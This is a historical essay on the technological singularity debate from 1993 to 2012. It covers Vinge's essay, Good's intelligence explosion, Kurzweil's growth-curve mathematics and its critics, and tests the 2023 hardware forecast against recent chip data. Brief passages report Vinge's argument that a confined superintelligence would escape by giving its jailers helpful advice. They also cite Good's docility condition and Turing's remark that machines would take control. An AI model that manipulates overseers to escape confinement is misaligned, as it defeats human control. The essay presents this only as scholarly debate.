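# The Technological Singularity in Public Debate, 1993 to 2012: Predictions, Promises and Sceptics

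## What people meant by the singularity

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence, or runaway technical change, makes the future radically unlike the past. Writers disagreed about which of the two would cause this change, whether it would take a moment or decades, and whether anyone could describe what would follow. The forecast reached a wide public between 1993, when the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a NASA symposium, and 2012, the year of the last Singularity Summit conference. In those two decades the term covered predictions about computer speed, thinking machines, brain implants and the end of ageing, so people who argued about "the singularity" were often talking about different things.

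### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Ulam's (1958) obituary of the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann, who had died the year before. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it made in human life. This progress, Ulam wrote, gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. That sentence is the only evidence of the conversation. Ulam gave no date for it and did not put the sentence in quotation marks, although he did quote the remark just before it, in which von Neumann worried that people might one day lose interest in science. Later writers, including the American inventor Ray Kurzweil in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), presented the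 paraphrase as a direct quotation.

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function breaks down. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, where their equations give infinite density. Von Neumann's metaphor, if it was his, suggested a breakdown but not its cause.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, proposed a cause in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than people are. It could design a better machine, which could then design one better still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and concluded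 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote the passage often omit that condition, and they also tend to leave out the paper's opening line, where Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Both parts of this idea had appeared before 1965. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser (2012) notes that Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, and that Good described the intelligence explosion in 1959.

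Vinge applied von Neumann's word, "singularity", to the mechanism Good had described. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and had written about enhanced minds since his teens. According to *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), he wrote "Bookworm, Run!", a story about linking a mind to a machine, in his last year of high school in 1962. In January 1983 he published a one-page opinion piece in the popular science magazine *Omni* that compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. Vinge listed the piece in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." The pseudonymous blogger Socrates (2012) reproduced the page in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* as the first use of the term in its modern sense.

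### Vinge's argument of 1993

Most later writers cite the essay Vinge wrote ten years after *Omni*. It began with four ways in which people might bring about superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and cleverer than anyone. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single entity. Interfaces between people and computers might grow so close that the user counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The number of routes was part of the argument, because if one failed the others would still be open, and in 2010 Vinge still called this breadth one of the strongest reasons for expecting the event. But the routes are less independent than they look, because by Vinge's own account three of the four depended largely on better computer hardware. He expected success within thirty years because hardware was improving steadily.

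Animals adapt to new problems, but seldom faster than natural selection works, because they can test a design only by whether the creatures that have it survive. Humans can run the test in their heads by asking "what if", and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does. Vinge argued that minds able to run such simulations faster still would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of animals. Such minds would also work on creating still more intelligent minds, on a shorter timescale. The analogy is strongest for problems that a thinker can settle by simulation. A drug trial in living patients takes as long as the patients take to respond, however fast the experimenter thinks.

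Vinge also argued that if the minds driving events are beyond human minds, human models of how events unfold stop working. He wrote of "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His evidence came from his fellow writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate carefully from known science. They had once placed the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations ran into it within decades, and they had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". In *Technological Singularity*, a later annotated version of the essay, Vinge observed that writers of space adventures had since found various ways to keep superhuman machines out of their plots. This evidence shows that novelists found it hard to foresee such a future, but not that nobody could.

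The case for unpredictability rests mainly on a distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, which people can more or less imagine. A strongly superhuman mind differs in kind. Vinge illustrated the difference by arguing that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed through a thousand years of experience, would probably still not arrive at a single human insight. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and to copy, merge and resize parts of themselves to suit the problem. Even basic ideas such as "self" would then no longer apply in their familiar form.

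Vinge thought von Neumann's idea of the singularity was weaker than his own because von Neumann, as Ulam reported him, seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress going very fast. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

Vinge also described how the prediction could fail. Neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, or thinking machines might prove impossible. Hardware would then become very powerful, but engineers could not automate the design work needed to improve it further, the growth curves would level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up". He likened that world to the one the biologist Gunther Stent had forecast in 1969, a golden age that was also an end of progress. In a set of replies to critics in 1998, Vinge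 half-jokingly summed up the failure as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Under Vinge's rule, such exponential growth in hardware brings only steady, straight-line improvement in what computers can do.

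### Separate machines or amplified people

Good wrote about a machine separate from its makers. Vinge also considered making people smarter through computers, implants, networks or biology, which he called intelligence amplification (IA) to distinguish it from artificial intelligence (AI). He thought IA would be easier than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind, and adding to a working brain should be simpler than understanding one well enough to make another. IA was also already under way, though most of its developers did not see their work as IA. Vinge guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

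His suggested projects were modest compared with his forecast. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer, to see what the pair could do that neither could alone. He also wanted portable access to networks, and decision-support programs that took guidance from the user as well as giving it. He proposed low-bandwidth links into the brain, where even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus. He thought the internet was developing faster than anything else on the list and might bring about the singularity first.

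The choice between AI and IA mattered because of control. Vinge had hoped that IA would be the safe route, since people would take part in the change instead of watching it, but he admitted that he lost this hope while writing the essay. He warned that amplifying a few individuals could create a sinister elite. He also thought that, because humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, a mind built from nothing might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". Vinge (2010), in notes for a talk to AI researchers, held to this view: abrupt amplification would not be especially safe, because "we humans are naturally bloody-minded", though a gradual version might be. He was no more reassuring about pure AI. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and using only their checked results. Vinge replied that a prisoner who thinks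 a million times faster than the jailers would eventually give them helpful advice that also enabled the prisoner to escape.

### The people who took up the idea

Vinge's first serious readers were mostly transhumanists, people who hold that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of one of them, described a "fractious quasi-utopian movement" whose members expected accelerating technology to transform both society and biology. Singularitarians hold a narrower position. They expect the singularity and want to help bring it about safely, whereas a transhumanist may think it is a fantasy.

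Much of the early argument took place on the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group founded in California. Hanson (1998) invited 34 scientists, writers and futurists to criticise Vinge's idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge answered, and two weeks of open debate followed. Several of the people discussed below took part.

- Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines and synthesizers, became the best-known popular advocate of the singularity.
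- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute, which organised the summits.
- Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher later at Oxford, wrote on superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field.
- Robin Hanson, an economist, accepted that machines might one day match people but doubted much of what Vinge inferred from it.
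- Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropians, thought human-level AI plausible and a quick jump from there to superintelligence much less so.
- Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, produced the estimates of the brain's computing power that Vinge relied on.
- K. Eric Drexler brought nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, to a general readership in 1986.
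- James Randi, a stage magician who investigated paranormal claims, was the public face of the sceptics' movement, the organised effort to test such claims.

### Three claims under one word

By 2007 the word had spread so widely that Yudkowsky (2007) complained of different ideas being mixed into "Singularity paste". In an essay on the "schools" of singularity thought, he separated three claims, each with a modest form and a strong one.

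| Claim | Modest form | Strong form | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, the futurist John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away and reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |
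| Limit to prediction | Minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind | Nobody can foresee what a smarter mind will do without being as smart | Vinge |

The modest forms of these claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong forms tend to conflict. Someone who predicts the technology of 2099 from a smooth curve cannot consistently believe that the future after superhuman intelligence is wholly unpredictable, or that progress will depart from that curve once machines do the designing.

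Even in their modest forms, the claims are logically independent. For example, if computers, materials and medicines improved faster every decade while human engineers still did all the designing, change would accelerate without an intelligence explosion. Vinge accepted a case of this kind in 1998, when he agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not amount to a singularity.

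An intelligence explosion could also occur without a history of accelerating progress. The Singularity Institute suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", rather than a hardware problem that Moore's law would solve. Such an insight could come even if chips had stopped improving.

Accelerating progress and an intelligence explosion can both occur while the future stays partly predictable. In *Re: Black Goo*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) noted that if the singularity means the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, it would not occur for anyone who found a way to say something meaningful about the future of intelligence, even amid immensely fast change and tight feedback. In chess, for example, nobody weaker than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could reliably predict its next move, but a spectator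 could predict with some confidence that it would beat an amateur.

Lastly, prediction can fail without an intelligence explosion. If biologists produced a few hundred people far cleverer than anyone before them, and these people never found out how to produce anyone cleverer still, there would be no feedback loop, but the rest of humanity still could not foresee what they would invent. Vinge's position in 1998 allowed for this. He reduced his idea to two points, that superhuman intelligence looked achievable within a few more years of technical progress and that it would yield progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Neither point concerns speed, and he described very rapid change as only a plausible side effect.

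Whether an explosion occurs depends on how much further improvement each gain in intelligence produces. Yudkowsky compared the process to nuclear fission: it runs away if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and dies out below that threshold. If each gain in a line of machines is half the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the machines never become more than about 21 per cent better than the original. Good's argument establishes that the loop exists but not which side of the threshold it falls on, and Good did not specify what the loop must include. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a much later analysis, distinguishes a loop that needs only better software from one that also needs better chip designs and one that needs new chip factories as well. Factories take years to build, so the slowest loop would look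 very unlike Vinge's change in "the blink of an eye".

Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the word and called the limit to prediction its original meaning. He is right about the modern usage, although Ulam's sentence is 25 years older and concerns acceleration. Some who took the subject seriously stopped using the word. At the start of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom declined to discuss "the miscellaneous notions sometimes gathered under the rubric of 'the singularity'".

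### Whether anyone could describe what came after

Kurzweil and Vinge, the two writers most closely tied to the word, agreed on more than their readers tended to assume. Kurzweil started from accelerating change. His "law of accelerating returns" states that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage builds the tools for the next. He also described an intelligence explosion, in which a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, would make themselves even more intelligent. But he denied that anything would literally become infinite. Mathematically, he wrote, "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and growth rates stay finite; the curve only looks vertical to people with present-day minds. Vinge did not believe in infinities either. He told his critics in 1998 that he had meant the word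 in its general relativity sense, a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one is needed. He conceded that the label's greatest weakness was its suggestion of something "going infinite".

Vinge and Kurzweil disagreed about how much people can know about life after the singularity. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, preserved in a database of predictions at Elon University, Vinge said he chose the word because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Kurzweil thought that human powers of abstraction were enough to make meaningful statements about life afterwards. He predicted that most experience would move into virtual reality and that most intelligence would be nonbiological, but that civilisation would remain human because this intelligence would derive from human designs. He also predicted that people would merge with their technology, and that their ability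 to understand events would grow along with the events. That last point is his best reply to Vinge, but it would help only people who had already merged, not a forecaster in 2001.

Vinge softened his position under criticism. Hanson had argued that a goldfish cannot understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all, whereas a creature that can should be able to understand a higher mind at least in outline. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He even described a superhuman that people could imagine fairly well, with a conscious self no deeper than a human's and extraordinarily good intuition produced by vast unconscious processing. He still leaned towards the strong claim, but he defended the milder one. In *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), a message to the Extropians' list, Hanson found little to object to in "qualitatively less understandable"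 and turned to how fast the change would come. Twelve years later Vinge said that nobody yet knew any more about the world after the singularity.

Kurzweil confidently predicted that by the end of the twenty-first century nonbiological intelligence would be "trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence". That figure depends on growth continuing along the same curve after machines overtake the people who had been producing it. If Good was right about what such machines would do, the old curve should stop being a guide at that point.

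## How Kurzweil derived dates from growth curves

Kurzweil got his dates by plotting how much computing $1,000 had bought at different times in the twentieth century, fitting a curve to the points and extending it into the twenty-first. He measured both computers and brains in calculations per second (cps), so he could read off the year in which $1,000 would buy as much calculation as one brain performs. The theory behind the curve is his law of accelerating returns. He set out its mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, a six-page appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

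### The law and its five paradigms

In Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, feedback produces exponential growth, as when engineers design a new chip on computers built from the last one. Kurzweil added a second feedback loop, in which people put more resources into a process as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself increases and growth becomes double exponential. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, called the resources for this growth "relatively unbounded" because each stage provides better tools for the next and a changing environment keeps providing new options.

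Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers, from the machines that processed the 1890 US census to the personal computers of about 2000. These machines used, in turn, electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, so he called it the fifth paradigm of computing, not the source of the trend. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

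Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve of slow growth, rapid growth and levelling off. He argued that as a technology approaches its limit, more money goes into developing a replacement. In the 1950s, for example, engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still maintain a vacuum, and by then transistors already had a market in portable radios. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

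Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that Kurzweil went beyond Vinge by moving from single S-curves to an exponential built out of them. They also describe a forerunner, the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended it to human thought and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams, too, had a real trend with a real doubling time, but he could not tell from it how long the trend would last.

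### From two equations to a double exponential

The appendix uses three quantities: V, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys; W, the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers; and t, time. Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), which is exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. Kurzweil thought V = c₁W was a conservative assumption because the gains from independent innovations multiply. For example, a circuit that runs twice as fast and an algorithm that needs half as many steps together give a fourfold gain.

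Ordinary exponential growth would not bend upwards on a logarithmic chart, as his data did. He therefore added N, the resources that people devote to computation, and assumed that these also grow exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

The solution is W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)], an exponential inside an exponential. The percentage growth rate of knowledge now rises with N instead of staying constant.

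Under the slightly stronger assumption that dW/dt = W^a with a greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. With a = 2 and a starting value of 1, W = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and infinity at t = 1. Kurzweil rejected this result because he found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources", and because his data matched a double exponential. He instead proposed dW/dt = W + W ln W, where the logarithm represents a network effect in which each user's gain is proportional to the logarithm of the network's size. This equation also gives a double exponential.

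The feedback argument by itself is compatible with steady growth, accelerating growth or a true mathematical singularity, depending on how much existing knowledge speeds up the creation of more. Kurzweil used the data to choose among them. But the data do not fit his explanation very well. In the model, c₄ is the growth rate of resources for computation, and his fitted curve requires it to be about 1.2 per cent a year. Resources for computing would then have grown only 3.4-fold in the twentieth century, while the world economy grew more than thirtyfold. The dates therefore come only from fitting the curve to the data, although the equations give a reason to expect a curve of this shape.

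### Reading dates off the curve

The fitted curve, with S in cps per $1,000, is:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 bought a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second, or a little less than one a day. In 2000 the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The doubling time along the curve falls from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and eleven months in 2023.

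Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the function of every brain region would take 10^16 calculations per second. The exponent in his growth formula must then equal 16, so 3.4 raised to the power (year − 1900)/100 must equal 27/6, or 4.5. That happens at the end of 2022, which he rounded to 2023. The other dates follow in the same way.

| What the money buys | cps needed per $1,000 | Year on the curve |
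|---|---|---|
| One brain at 10^14 cps, for $1,000 | 10^14 | 2017 |
| One brain at 10^16 cps, for $1,000 | 10^16 | 2023 |
| One brain at 10^19 cps, for $1,000 | 10^19 | 2031 |
| One brain at 10^16 cps, for one cent | 10^21 | 2037 |
| Ten billion brains at 10^16 cps, for $1,000 | 10^26 | 2049 |

The 10^19 figure also comes from the appendix. It allows for simulating the important behaviour of every neuron and connection, and assumes 10^11 neurons with 10^3 connections each, 10^2 transactions per second and 10^3 calculations per transaction. The 10^14 figure is the low end of the range for functional simulation in Kurzweil's (2006) *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. His estimates of the computation needed to simulate the brain therefore differ by a factor of 100,000, but the dates derived from them are less than fifteen years apart.

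A thousandfold increase is only ten doublings, which take less than nine years on this part of the curve. If Kurzweil had underestimated the brain's computing capacity a thousandfold, as some critics told him, his assumptions would therefore delay the date by less than a decade. The growth rate affects the date far more. If computing per dollar had doubled every two years from its level on the curve in 2000, $1,000 would buy 10^16 cps only in about 2044, and enough for the more detailed simulation twenty years after that.

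The curve also leaves out software. It measures only computing capacity, and a machine with the brain's capacity but no suitable program would not think. Kurzweil called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He treated software separately, expecting to get it largely by reverse-engineering the brain. His better-known dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, depend on more than this curve.

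Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer, objected that processors and memory were improving exponentially but software was not. In *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil invited Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old personal computer, and pointed to reliable programs such as those that land aircraft. His reply fairly answers the complaint that software had got worse, but he gives no growth rate for software. Without one, nobody can use the hardware curve to date the arrival of a thinking machine.

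### Twenty thousand years of progress

Separately from the computing curve, Kurzweil claimed that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

Applying each decade's closing rate to the whole decade gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years of progress for the century. Adding up the rate continuously as it rises gives (10/ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years. Kurzweil evidently used closing rates, because his other figures fit them. He promised a century of progress in 25 years, which is 20 + 40 + 40 by closing rates but only 67 years by the continuous count. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of one of his talks, he promised 10,000 years of change in the next 90 years, which also fits closing rates.

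An error of 40 per cent hardly matters at this scale. The weakness is the unit, because engineers can measure calculations per second but nobody has defined a year of progress. Kurzweil relied on how quickly major innovations spread, which took about a century for the printing press and a few years for the mobile phone. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, took up another of his statements, that the progress of the twentieth century amounted to 20 years at the rate of 2000 and that the world would repeat it in 14 years and then in 7. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. A rate that doubles every decade would instead give intervals of about 12.5, 6.6 and 4.5 years, which shrink more and more slowly.

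The claim also covers far more than computers. *Singularity draft review* (2005), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, argued that outside information technology "the pace of technological change has slowed to a crawl". Its example was that the average American spent more time in the car on basic errands than a generation earlier. Kurzweil had already answered Lanier on this point, saying that "the processing and movement of information" was what grew exponentially, and that transport could remain at the top of its S-curve because communication now met many of the needs that travel used to meet. That may be true, but in 2001 he had applied the law to "all of technology", and a law restricted to information does not yield 20,000 years of progress in general.

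### Whether the curves level off

In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book for the journal *Technological Forecasting & Social Change*, Theodore Modis (2006), a physicist who forecasts growth trends for businesses, objected that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. Natural growth is logistic, meaning that its speed depends on both how much has already grown and how much room remains. Early on, logistic growth looks the same as exponential growth. Rabbits in a fenced field, for example, multiply exponentially at first, then more slowly as the grass runs out.

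Modis also attacked the double exponential, which Kurzweil found only when he divided performance by price. In Modis's view, this meant dividing one S-curve by another. Such a ratio can rise faster than an exponential for a time, but it can also rise more slowly, so the upward bend does not reliably predict future growth. Modis also did not accept the high correlation coefficients that Kurzweil printed on his charts, because a steep straight line and a nearly flat one can be perfectly correlated even though one would be a very poor forecast of the other.

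Kurzweil replied with the idea of a cascade, in which a new technology starts its own S-curve as the old one flattens. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) answered that a cascade can itself follow a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves, but each series as a whole levelled off. Kurzweil accepted that the matter and energy available for computing set a final ceiling, but he calculated that nobody would come near it in this century.

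Kurzweil often spoke of the "knee" of a curve, the stage at which growth starts to look explosive. Modis tried to locate the knee in world population, American oil production and Moore's law, and judged that in each case it came when growth had reached between 3 and 28 per cent of its ceiling. He concluded that a trend at its knee had less than a hundredfold growth left. In 2012 he lowered this limit to a factor of 14.

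This method is weak, as Modis's own examples show. He pointed out that an exponential has no knee, since the apparent bend moves when the vertical scale changes. The ceiling also depends heavily on which years are fitted. His curve for world population in the twentieth century levels off at about 9 billion, while his curve for population since the time of Christ levels off at 1,750 billion. If the method cannot place the ceiling on population within a factor of 100, it cannot find the ceiling of a computing curve from its early part either. Modis was right that the fit does not guarantee continued growth, but he had no better evidence of when growth would stop.

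### Milestones and innovations

Kurzweil's book opens with a different kind of chart. It plots major events, from the origin of life to the internet, by how long ago they happened and how soon the next one followed. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line that runs down towards the present. Kurzweil presented the chart as the work of 15 independent sources.

Modis recognised Kurzweil's data as his own. He had collected 14 lists of milestones for two articles. One list consisted of his own guesses, another came without dates, so he supplied them himself, and a third came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil added Modis's average of 13 of the lists as a fifteenth.

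Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, had raised a further problem with such lists, asking whether the trends only connect arbitrarily chosen data points. Kurzweil replied that adding more machines made the trend clearer, and that no calculator of 1901 could compete on price-performance with a computer of 2001. This settles the matter for computers, whose speed and price anyone can look up, but not for milestones, because people remember recent events in more detail than remote ones. Modis conceded that this alone could explain the crowding of recent milestones. An acquaintance had told him to add Facebook to his list, and he wondered whether anyone would remember it in a thousand years.

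Kurzweil claimed less for the chart when a critic cited an extension of its line into the future. He called the extension "utterly invalid" and said the chart showed only that change had accelerated. The chart therefore does not support any particular date. Modis did extend the trend. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update written twenty years after his first forecast, he noted that an exponential would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he had seen none. His S-curve puts the next milestone in about 2033, possibly as a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But his conclusion that no milestones had appeared depends on the same kind of judgement as the original lists, since someone else could nominate an event from those years.

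Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, argued that innovation was already in decline. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005), he took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The curve he fitted to this rate peaked in 1873. Patents granted to US residents, per head of the US population, peaked in 1916. Huebner estimated that technology had reached 85 per cent of its economic limit, the most that would ever be economically worthwhile to develop, and would reach 95 per cent in 2038.

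Kurzweil told New Scientist's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) that Huebner had used "an arbitrary list" of events with no basis as a measure of innovation. The criticism is sound, but it applies equally to the milestones in Kurzweil's own book. Drexler suggested tracking capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computation, and added that some had followed exponential trends and others had not. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, which was also sceptical, said Huebner sounded "as kooky as Kurzweil".

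The main problem with Huebner's measure is that it divides innovations by population. Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, and that only the number per head had fallen. Kurzweil's law concerns total progress, which can accelerate while each person contributes less, provided that population or funding grows fast enough. Huebner's data do suggest that new ideas were getting harder to find. He also proposed that people were reaching the limits of the human brain, and he named artificial intelligence among the inventions that might reverse the decline.

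### The scale used for intelligence

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, observed in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that exponential growth in intelligence "depends entirely on the scale used to measure intelligence". An exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On Kurzweil's curve, computing per $1,000 rises about four-million-fold between 2000 and 2023, but its logarithm rises only from 9.4 to 16. Both descriptions are correct, and the hardware data do not show which of them a machine's ability would follow. If Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint" held and software improved only with the logarithm of hardware power, even a double exponential in hardware would yield only a slow, ordinary exponential in what computers can do.

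This objection applies when Kurzweil moves from calculation to intelligence, as in his forecast of machines trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human minds. A machine that calculates a thousand times faster than a brain is not a thousand times more intelligent in any sense psychologists can measure. The objection does not apply to his curve itself, because calculations per second are a physical quantity with a natural zero.

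Walsh also complained that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one. Kurzweil had already conceded this, and in 2006 he explained that he meant the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outsider cannot easily see, not a point of infinite density.

Walsh also doubted a runaway because problems may get harder faster than machines get better at them, an effect the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had called the "complexity brake". Another reason was that the work required for some problems grows faster than any exponential improvement in computers. Walsh still expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years.

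### Testing the 2023 hardware date

The first date on the curve is 2023, when Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second. Whether it did depends on what counts as a calculation. Chips can process numbers in shorter formats, which are faster but less precise. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, so it understates how fast the same chips are in AI work. In that work, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports a steady move to lower precision.

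The choice of numerical precision affects the trend as well as the level. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the chips' speed doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic, every 1.67 years in 32-bit and every two to four years in 64-bit. They warn that comparing 16-bit results from old chips with 4-bit results from new ones nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Sixteen bits is a reasonable standard for Kurzweil's forecast, because in 2001 he assumed that the calculations that mattered after 2000 would be the less demanding ones used in neural networks.

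Epoch AI also estimates how much computing power buyers of AI chips get per dollar. It multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that chips using different number formats can be compared. The average dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. At those rates, $1,000 bought 5.6 × 10^14 and 1.4 × 10^15 bit-operations per second, respectively.

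| What counts as one calculation | Early 2023 | End of 2025 | Shortfall from 10^16 in early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 16-bit operation | 3.5 × 10^13 | 8.8 × 10^13 | about 290-fold |
| An 8-bit operation | 7.0 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^14 | about 140-fold |
| A single bit-operation | 5.6 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^15 | about 18-fold |

The forecast failed at every precision, including the last, which no one would use for a brain simulation. The figures also favour Kurzweil because they use the chips' theoretical peak speed and exclude the cost of electricity and the rest of the computer. Two adjustments would help his forecast, but neither is large enough to close the gap. Prices are in 2025 dollars, and inflation since 2005 accounts for less than a factor of two. The series also omits consumer graphics cards, which are usually cheaper per calculation than data-centre chips, but not hundreds of times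 cheaper.

In 16-bit terms, the hardware of early 2023 matched the curve's value for 2015, so the forecast was about eight years too early. By the end of 2025 the gap had grown to more than nine years. Performance per dollar was doubling every 1.7 years, whereas the curve required doubling every eleven months, and faster later. If the measured rate holds, $1,000 will buy 10^16 cps in about 2037, and the 10^19 cps needed for detailed simulation in the mid-2050s. At the end of 2025, $1,000 could almost buy 10^14 cps, Kurzweil's lowest estimate of the brain's capacity, which the curve had predicted for 2017.

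So growth continued, but its rate did not keep rising as it would on a double exponential curve. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional computing to replace flat chips, but the growth did not come from that. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute much of it to integrated circuits specialised for particular tasks, such as multiplying the grids of numbers that neural networks use.

The same data count against Modis, who argued in 2012 that none of the trends behind the singularity could grow more than 14-fold between the knee of its curve and its ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's GB300 chip is about 37 times more cost-effective than its 2016 P100. Modis also expected computing to fall far short of Kurzweil's numbers, mainly because people would stop wanting more of it, as they had stopped wanting faster cars. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, up from less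 than $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023.

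## How the idea reached a wide public

In the 1990s people learned about the singularity mainly from science fiction and the Extropians' email list. By 2012 Glenn Beck, a conservative American broadcaster with a mass following, had given it a chapter in one of his books. By then the idea had also spread through bestsellers, an alarmed cover story in Wired, an annual conference, a private school on a NASA campus, two films and a long feature in the New York Times, and each new audience had heard a somewhat different claim.

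### Extropians and novelists

The first organised audience for the singularity already wanted most of what its proponents promised. Max More and Tom Morrow (born Tom Bell) started *Extropy* magazine, subtitled *Vaccine for Future Shock*, in 1988. The first issue's list of subjects, quoted in Becker's (2025) book chapter on Kurzweil and his predecessors, *Machines of Loving Grace*, included artificial intelligence, life extension, libertarian politics, space colonisation and the "intelligent use of psychochemicals".

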